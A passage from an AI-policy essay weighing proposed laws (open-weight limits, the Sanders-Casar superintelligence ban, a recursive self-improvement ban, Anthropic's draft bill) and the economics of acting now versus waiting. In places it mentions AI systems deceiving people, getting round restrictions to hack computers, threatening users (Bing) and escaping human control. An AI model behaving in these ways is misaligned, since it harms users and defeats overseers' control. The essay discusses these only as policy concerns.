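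Howard also argues that the restrictions would be unenforceable, since thieves can copy weights at almost no cost and volunteers could train models together on their gaming computers. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of concentrated power, because if everyone could easily get round the restrictions, no company would keep its advantage for long. The two claims are compatible only if the restrictions stop law-abiding people but not thieves, spies and large organisations, which may well happen if the law is badly enforced.

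A rough calculation suggests that the gaming computers are a real possibility but a poor way to evade the law. Suppose each computer contributes 10 trillion useful operations per second. A million of them would then take

10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 10^13) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which some American rules apply. If slow home internet connections made the computers ten times less effective, it would take more than three years. In either case, the organisers could hardly recruit a million households in secret.

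The main reply to Howard is that wide access also spreads dangerous abilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, took the kind of AI software they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. Within hours they had about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software predicted would be far more toxic. They did not make any of the new molecules, which would have taken laboratory skill and materials, so the exercise shows how AI might help an attacker with one step of several.

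Whether publishing a model's weights is safer than restricting them depends on how many people gain access and how well others can defend against misuse. Suppose ten organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting a mass attack with it. Together they would make 0.01 attempts per year on average. If publication gives the model to 10,000 groups, each with a 0.001% chance per year, the average rises to 0.1. Publication is then safer only if defenders who gain access to the model stop more than nine in ten attempts. Howard would also count the danger that one of the original ten uses its exclusive access to seize power. If that adds 0.05 equally bad disasters per year, publication is safer if the defenders stop more than four in ten attempts.

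Defenders might be able to respond quickly enough in one field and not in another. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can develop, make and distribute a vaccine that quickly. A limit on open weights could therefore help prevent biological attacks but weaken computer security, by withholding a tool that defenders need more than attackers do. A national limit would also leave foreign models available. An American law, for example, would not stop DeepSeek from continuing to publish its weights.

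Publishing a model's weights is one of the few decisions in AI policy that nobody can reverse, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have made. A government can lift a restriction on publication later, which favours delay when a model might be dangerous, even for someone who hopes that its developer will eventually publish it. The case for delay weakens if the restriction lasts long enough for a few companies to entrench themselves using their private models. In July 2024, an agency of the US Commerce Department recommended against restricting open weights at that time, but advised the government to gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

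### Lists of banned and high-risk uses

Howard would regulate what people do with AI and leave them free to develop it. He supports the EU's approach of identifying "high-risk" applications and making the people responsible for them liable. The AI Act requires safeguards for uses such as helping employers choose staff, banks judge borrowers or schools grade pupils. It forbids fewer uses, including "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons.

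This approach deals with recognisable harms and lets a start-up build a model without asking permission. The law can change how an employer or a bank behaves because each is easy to find and has a reputation to lose.

A general-purpose model is harder to fit into such a list because it has no single use. The AI Act partly solves this by shifting responsibility. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the legal duties of a provider of high-risk AI. This makes sense for an employer, but a small firm that bought only access to the model may not know how it was trained, so it depends on the developer for much of the information it needs.

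A developer could instead try to stop forbidden uses itself, but it would have to guess what each user intends, and a biology student and an attacker may type the same words. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million questions a day, and 100 come from people who want to build a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 innocent ones.

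Howard goes further and argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is too strong by his own account, because he expects people to steal models, and a list of forbidden uses will not deter a thief who is planning mass murder. For such cases he suggests protecting what an attacker would need. For example, if someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing those printers would be less work than policing the world's computers. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

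A list of restricted AI uses could backfire if it kept people from a beneficial use that resembles a dangerous one. For example, a ban on using AI to predict how a virus might become more infectious would hinder attackers but also vaccine developers, who are more likely to obey it. Legislators can usually correct this by adding an exception. In the EU, the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses under its existing powers, but changing the list of forbidden uses takes new legislation, as the ban on nudification apps did.

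### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill, described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

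The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition while drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Even the narrower version's scope depends heavily on whether a system has to beat an average person or the best specialist in each field.

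The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

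The most disputed part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

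Del Schlangen argues in the Reason article that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. His best evidence is what the sponsors said when they announced the bill: today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait, and can automate research to build smarter AI. If both statements are true and the bill means what it appears to mean, those models would be illegal the day it takes effect.

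Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This addresses the fear that the bill would shut down every chatbot and research tool, but not Schlangen's criticism, which concerns the most capable models. A supporter could reply more directly that the bill is meant to cover those models. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. But a pause would be enough to prevent that. A ban on possessing models with a listed trait would go further and could remove tools that hospitals and software companies already rely on.

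A ban on traits could also discourage companies from looking for them, because a developer that tests whether its model can deceive people may produce evidence used to convict it. Schlangen objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But covering recklessness may reduce the problem, since a company that deliberately avoided an obvious test could be reckless. The developer would still have reason to choose the least thorough test that a court would accept.

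### How the pause would end

Congress would call the pause temporary, but its length would depend on how quickly the government built a new department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by staffing the new department quickly and issuing weak rules, and senators who supported the pause could prolong it by delaying appointments.

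If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a dollar would buy about 2.7 times as much at the end of a three-year pause as at the start. When the pause was lifted, developers might immediately train much larger models, so that regulators saw a sudden jump instead of gradual progress. The new department could prevent this by raising the permitted size in steps, if Congress gave it the power to do so and companies did not persuade it to skip steps.

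Foreign developers could keep working during a compulsory American pause. Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose such a pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But the pause would start before anyone had signed one, so it could let a less careful developer take the lead.

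In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, draws a similar distinction between parts of the bill. He supports a dedicated agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

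Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrain have endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. His uncertainty about the technology leads him to support a ban, while advocates of caution want the government to wait because they are unsure about the ban itself. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, is less uncertain about the technology and considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course.

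### Banning AI that builds better AI

Casar also wants a narrower law. In November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He described a "skinny bill" on the subject as a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

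The case for such a ban is that this kind of research could advance too quickly for anyone to oversee. A day before Casar's call, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

Legislators would have to decide what to ban. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A ban on using AI for AI research could apply to an engineer who asks a chatbot to find a bug. A ban on models that are able to do AI research would apply even to a model that nobody had ever used that way, including one that a hospital had bought to write software.

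Limiting the share of research work that AI may do is difficult too. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work in a research project and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of the work makes the project twice as fast, automating 80% makes it five times as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. When AI does most of the work, a small error in measuring its share leads to a large error in estimating the speed of research. A regulator would do better to measure the speed directly, but the speed also depends on how many chips and researchers a company has.

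The ban could backfire by slowing safety research, which also uses AI. A company might have more time to study its models, but only with slower tools. An exemption for safety research would help, but a system that can find flaws in a model can often help build a better one, and companies would be tempted to describe their ordinary work as safety research. Some might also hide the prohibited work, since it happens inside their own data centres.

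A foreign laboratory could gain a lead by automating its research while this ban was in force, and Congress would find that lead harder to undo than the ban.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed something very different. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

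Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, independent evaluators would examine the leading laboratories and their models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and they would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government would then need a judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model.

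The Sanders-Casar bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Anthropic's draft would allow the release unless the government proved its case against it. Anthropic's draft would therefore do little damage if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated. It would leave developers free to try different methods and still let the government act in an emergency.

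The weakness of this approach is that a model may be worth blocking long before a disaster is imminent. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, and blocking a safe one would cause 2. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, releasing it causes 10 units of harm on average, while blocking it causes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Blocking is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2/102, or about 2%. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "more likely than not" would allow the model's release.

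The evaluators might also be too lenient because they hope to be hired again, since laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued complicated mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. A regulator could reduce this pressure on evaluators by choosing the evaluator and billing the laboratory.

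In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. He also fears that passing it would use up Congress's current willingness to act. Because the draft would override some state laws, states might be unable to fill the gaps.

Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) noted that the episode put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive.

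Neither this draft nor the Sanders-Casar bill is law. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and can change the wording when they do. The table compares the current versions.

| Proposal | What it fixes | How it could do more harm than good | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing frontier developers | Who | The board protects careless incumbents from careful newcomers | Repeal, or let licences expire; easier if nobody can sell them |
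| Single government project | Who | Its leaders escape oversight, or China races harder | Reopen the field in stages while private firms still have the skills |
| International monopoly | Who | One faction captures it, or members keep secret projects | Members agree how to divide the models, which would be dangerous |
| Limits on open weights | Who | Defenders lose more than attackers, or a few companies entrench themselves | Publish the weights later; nobody can undo publication |
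| Lists of banned and high-risk uses | Purposes | Law-abiding people give up beneficial uses and attackers carry on | Add exceptions or amend the list |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Who and how | Less careful foreign developers take the lead, or companies avoid looking for banned traits | The pause ends once the department is ready; the permanent ban needs repeal |
| Ban on AI that builds better AI | Purposes or how, depending on the wording | Safety research slows, or the work moves abroad or into secret | Repeal or expiry, though a foreign lead could remain |
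| Anthropic's draft | When the government may block a model | Dangerous models pass because the risk is not yet imminent, and states cannot step in | Congress passes a stronger law or gives powers back to the states |

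## When waiting is better than acting, and when it is not

Congress could pass a bill of this kind soon or leave the subject alone for several years. Two premises of the argument for caution favour waiting. The first is that governments will know more later about whether bold interventions help or harm, and the second is that waiting does less harm than a lasting mistake. Economists have analysed choices like this since the 1970s, when some were asking how much wild land to save from development.

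### The value of keeping a choice open

A government that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it can't restore the valley once it has been flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that this difference should count in favour of preserving the valley, because people may later learn more about how much it is worth. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Both arguments hold even if the government is not averse to risk.

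Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the idea with two periods. If the government develops the valley in the first period, the valley stays developed in the second. If it holds off, it learns what each choice would be worth and then picks the better one. Option value is the gain from picking after learning instead of before:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

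where E stands for the expected value. This can't be negative, since a government that learns something new can always ignore it.

Fisher adds that postponing a decision is valuable only if the government learns something by waiting and can still act on what it learns. With AI, the government could learn nothing by waiting, or learn something too late to act on it.

### A rule in two periods

A hypothetical AI rule illustrates the choice between acting now and waiting. If AI is dangerous, the rule is worth +3 in the first period and +7 in the second. If AI is not dangerous, the rule is worth −2 in the first period and −10 in the second. The two cases are equally likely, and everyone knows which is true by the start of the second period.

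| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is not dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule for good | 3 + 7 = 10 | −2 − 10 = −12 | −1 |
| Wait, then adopt only if needed | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Adopt now, repeal at cost *c* if not needed | 3 + 7 = 10 | −2 − *c* | 4 − *c*/2 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is far better than adopting the rule permanently. All 3.5 units of waiting's value are option value. A government that expected to learn nothing would never adopt the rule, because the rule's average value in the second period is 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.5.

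Adopting the rule now and repealing it if necessary is better than waiting when 4 − *c*/2 is more than 3.5, so repeal must cost less than 1 unit. If repeal costs between 1 and 10 units, the government should wait. Above 10, repeal costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the government would keep even a bad rule, and adopting it now would make it permanent.

A permanent rule can still be the better choice if it prevents enough harm early. If the early harm prevented is *E* instead of the 3 in the table, the permanent rule is worth 0.5 × (*E* + 7) − 6. This exceeds 3.5 only when *E* is more than 12, four times the original figure.

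The best choice also depends on how likely AI is to be dangerous. If the chance is 70%, the government should act now as long as repeal costs less than 5 units. Above 80%, even the permanent rule is better than waiting.

In this example, how easily the law can be repealed matters more than when it passes. If repeal cost nothing, acting now would be worth 4 units, only half a unit more than waiting. Raising the cost of repeal to 10 units lowers the value of acting now by 5 units. A legislator who is unsure about a licensing law would therefore do better to work on how Congress could end it than to argue over whether to pass it this year or in three years. But making repeal easier can also reduce the law's early benefit, because companies may not prepare for a rule they expect to disappear.

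### Irreversible harm on both sides

Anyone who applies the story of the valley to AI has to decide what the dam stands for. Those who urge caution about legislating usually think it stands for the law. Their critics think it stands for AI itself, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publication or undo a catastrophe, whereas a legislature can at least try to repeal a law.

The example can represent this objection in two ways. First, dangerous AI might do great damage before a late rule could stop it. If an early rule would prevent 100 units of this damage instead of 3, adopting it permanently is worth 47.5, and waiting is still worth only 3.5. Second, a late rule might achieve less because AI is already everywhere. If a late rule is worth 1 unit instead of 7, waiting is worth only 0.5, and acting now is better whenever repeal loses less than 7 units. In both cases, a rule that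 the government can repeal at a loss of less than 10 units is better than a permanent one.

Regulation can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, makes this point about environmental policy, where people may never recover the benefits they lose or the money a policy makes them spend. If Congress repeals a testing requirement, AI companies can't recover what they spent on systems to meet it. More seriously, if a pause in AI development delays a medicine by three years, repealing the pause won't help the patients who died waiting for the medicine.

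The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that people who invoke irreversibility tend to look at only one side of a decision. He mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone protective measures. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The strong form would forbid a potentially harmful activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

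Sunstein largely accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, but thinks that the strong form rules out every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain that the drug is safe, some patients whom the drug would have saved will die. In AI, the strong form would forbid both training a frontier model and passing a licensing law, because the developer could not prove beforehand that the model was safe, and the law's sponsors could not prove that it would not give the lead to a more reckless country.

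The weak form is easier to accept because it settles fewer questions. It is a reply to people who oppose every AI law because the danger is unproven, but it does not help a legislator choose between a reporting duty and a ban. Sunstein's own suggestion, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's, is that a government should be willing to make some extra sacrifice to keep its options open when a harm would be irreversible, as long as it also counts the irreversible losses its precautions would cause.

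*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the trade-off in climate economics between acting now and waiting to learn more. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. Studies with realistic figures mostly favour an early carbon tax. This result doesn't carry over to a permanent AI licence, because governments had good reason to expect a carbon tax to cut emissions and could repeal it.

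Waiting may also fail to keep options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier management research that a delayed decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on how much it can lose in the meantime, and a meaningful decision still to make at the end. A government that waits to act on frontier AI can't be sure of the first two.

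### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

Economists have also asked how quickly society should adopt AI itself. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector can switch to it at any time, but if the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

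Society starts with some belief that a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic with every year without one. If people first put the chance at 30%, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 10% a year, they lower their estimate to about 14% after ten years without one. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology in a few of the less risky sectors first and in the others later. Adoption usually speeds up only when people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

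Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can be a reason to go more slowly. The following invented figures show why. A sector produces 1 unit a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one, but after a disaster the new one would also cause 1.8 units of damage a year. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and people discount the future at 5%. For a sector that can't switch back, the cost in today's terms is

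1/(0.05 − 0.01) + 0.6/(0.05 − 0.03) = 25 + 30 = 55 units.

The first term is the lost output from the old technology, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces. With the beliefs above and an even chance of getting stuck, the sector should switch after about nine years. If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead, the cost of getting stuck rises to 85 units and the sector should wait about eleven years. The wait is longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the future it delays is long and prosperous.

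In this model, private companies would switch to the new technology too early because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ between sectors. If a government can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

All this depends on the model's assumption that people learn at the same rate whether every company uses the new technology or none does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without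 real use.

In a small version of his model, using AI brings a benefit of 2 units in each of two periods, but if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does 6 units of damage. With a 40% chance of harm, one period of use is worth 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4 units. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then stop, they will continue only in the 60% of cases where it is harmless, gaining another 2 units, so the whole plan is worth −0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 units. In this example, society should adopt AI quickly in order to learn, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

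If people can't stop, the same plan is worth 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8, so they should not begin. If the chance of harm is 30% and adoption can't be reversed, it is best to start by adopting AI in a little over half of its possible uses, which reveals some of the danger while limiting how many uses people are stuck with. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason to go slowly, but they disagree about whether people learn anything by doing so.

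Gans's assumption also affects the AI rule in the earlier example. That calculation assumed that the government would learn whether AI was dangerous even with the rule in force. If people can learn this only by using AI, and the rule stops them from using it, the government will know no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting the rule now is then worth at most 0.5 units, even if repeal is free, while waiting is still worth 3.5. A reporting duty avoids this problem because people keep using AI and the government sees more of what happens.

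However, learning from use may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Gans focuses mostly on harms that other technologies have caused before, such as lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, and largely sets aside more extreme risks. A city that discovers a chatbot is misleading voters can restrict it before the next election. But if the first clear sign that a model can escape human control is that it has escaped, people may no longer be able to act on what they have learned.

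In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and can't scale it back down. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and it either bears too little of the harm or gains too much from success. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator raises the cap sooner or later depending on what it has learned.

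The regulator does not need to set a minimum speed. A company that cares less than society does about the harm will hold back only for a good reason, such as private information that the technology is dangerous, and society benefits when it does. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace later with a better one.

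Advocates of caution may find this result uncomfortable because uncertainty and irreversibility lead here to a compulsory limit on how fast companies can scale up AI. That is a bold intervention, since it restricts how companies develop the technology. But the proof assumes that more of the technology is always better if it is safe and always worse if it is not, and that the regulator can measure its scale and enforce the cap. It also leaves out the possibility that a foreign rival ignores the limit or that the regulator gives in to lobbying.

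### The industry's growing political power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds politics to Gans's model. If people learn about AI's harms only as the industry grows, the industry will be more powerful by the time the government knows what to do. Collingridge described how a technology becomes hard to control after people have come to depend on it, but Callander is more concerned that its makers will stop the government from trying to control it.

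He argues that an industry's political power depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, where those voters live, how much the public sympathises with it, and how much money it has. A rich industry with few employees may therefore have less influence than its profits suggest. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, because it used the enormous value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

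The fourth premise of the argument for caution looks weaker if he is right. In the example, waiting is worth 3.5 units only if the government is certain to be able to adopt the rule later. If the industry has an even chance of blocking it, waiting is worth half as much, 1.75 units. Acting now is then better if repeal costs less than 4.5 units, rather than less than 1. This assumes that Congress could still repeal an unnecessary rule. Companies would probably support repeal, unless the rule had begun to protect them from competitors.

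Political power can also entrench a way of building AI. Callander expects the first successful companies to lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers will foresee this and copy those methods, since a company with a different approach could lose in Congress even if its product was better. Unlike repeatedly choosing the same nuclear reactor design, this copying doesn't build experience or lower costs. This lock-in would come from too little regulation at the start and the wrong regulation later.

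The government could adopt his remedies before it knows which rules are right. Congress could give authority over AI to one agency before the industry is strong enough to choose a friendlier one. He suggests that American finance might look different if the government had created its consumer protection bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s. Congress could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and public goodwill, so that no company has everything it needs to dominate politics.

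Callander offers a theory and does not measure how quickly the AI industry is gaining influence. The record so far is mixed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the weaker SB 53 a year later, and Anthropic agreed to revise its draft bill after critics objected. An even chance that the industry could block a future rule is only a guess, but anyone who recommends waiting five years needs a reason to think the chance is small.

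### How much evidence to demand

Politicians usually defend delay by asking for more evidence, and rarely by calculating option value. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach should rest on "empirical evidence and science". In the same year, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their position is close to the argument for caution, since most highly committal AI policies would be bold interventions.

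Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for proof have often been a way to avoid acting. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called such demands "a formula for inaction and delay".

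This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to technology companies that the article did not list. The article later carried a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations. But an argument can be sound even when people with an interest in it repeat it. Tobacco also differs from frontier AI because the industry was denying evidence that already existed. By 1965, researchers had compared death rates among many thousands of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened.

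Casper and colleagues' better argument is that the available evidence is skewed in one direction. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Harms that are easy to test for in a laboratory get more study than slow changes in society. A record of safe operation can also mislead: the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

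A company may even have reasons to avoid producing evidence of danger. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document in court. A government that asks for proof of danger before it requires any documentation gives developers another reason not to record it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a poor understanding of AI's risks can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason for governments to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems. They think the same ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, which cover how developers go about their work. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February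 2025, a government institute for AI.

The two sides are therefore closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. In 2025, Bommasani and many of his co-authors recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers. They also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Both sides would start with rules that produce information and see a case for requiring stronger evidence before bold interventions.

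A legislature has no clear answer when the information is incomplete and the danger may be close. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for stronger evidence may leave people exposed. In 2025 the report found that AI was already causing harm through scams and fake intimate images. The evidence on biological attacks and loss of control was only partial, and experts made very different predictions.

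Process rules have drawbacks as well. Casper and colleagues consider extra paperwork negligible compared with the risks of AI, which is a fair judgment for a company with billions in revenue. To those who fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation, they reply that this would happen because the reports persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. They do not discuss the possibility, found in one of the race models, that a developer may become less careful after learning how close a rival is.

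### Whether governments can learn fast enough

AI may be changing faster than governments can study it. The best recent evidence of its pace comes from METR, the evaluator whose estimate Casar's supporters could cite to support a ban on self-improving AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

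METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is becoming useful, or dangerous, twice as fast.

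Even so, the pace affects how long a government can reasonably study the problem before acting. The EU's institutions took more than three years to agree on the AI Act. At Anthropic's current speed, a law that took three years would arrive after six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and studies of the models available at the start would be of little use for judging the ones in use at the end. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

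Outsiders learn less than insiders do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence could intensify the race. But the removal leaves legislators relying on METR's judgement, which they can't check unless Congress obtains the full version. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) supports a proposal to subpoena that version.

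Companies' own publications may also lag behind what they know. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company considered it plausible that it had already passed that figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

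In the two-period example, waiting helps only if the government learns in time that AI is dangerous and can still pass the rule. In the table, *p* is the chance that both happen. Waiting is worth 3.5*p*, so it is worth less if slow learning lowers *p*. A permanent rule is better if the early harm it prevents exceeds 5 + 7*p*.

| Chance of learning in time and still being able to act | Value of waiting | Early harm at which a permanent rule is better |
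|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 12 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 10.25 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 6.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 |

Even in the bottom row, where waiting achieves nothing, the original rule is not worth adopting permanently, because it prevents only 3 units of early harm. A government that does not expect to learn more must still believe a permanent rule will do more good than harm, but it needs much less early benefit to justify one than a government that can count on learning in time.

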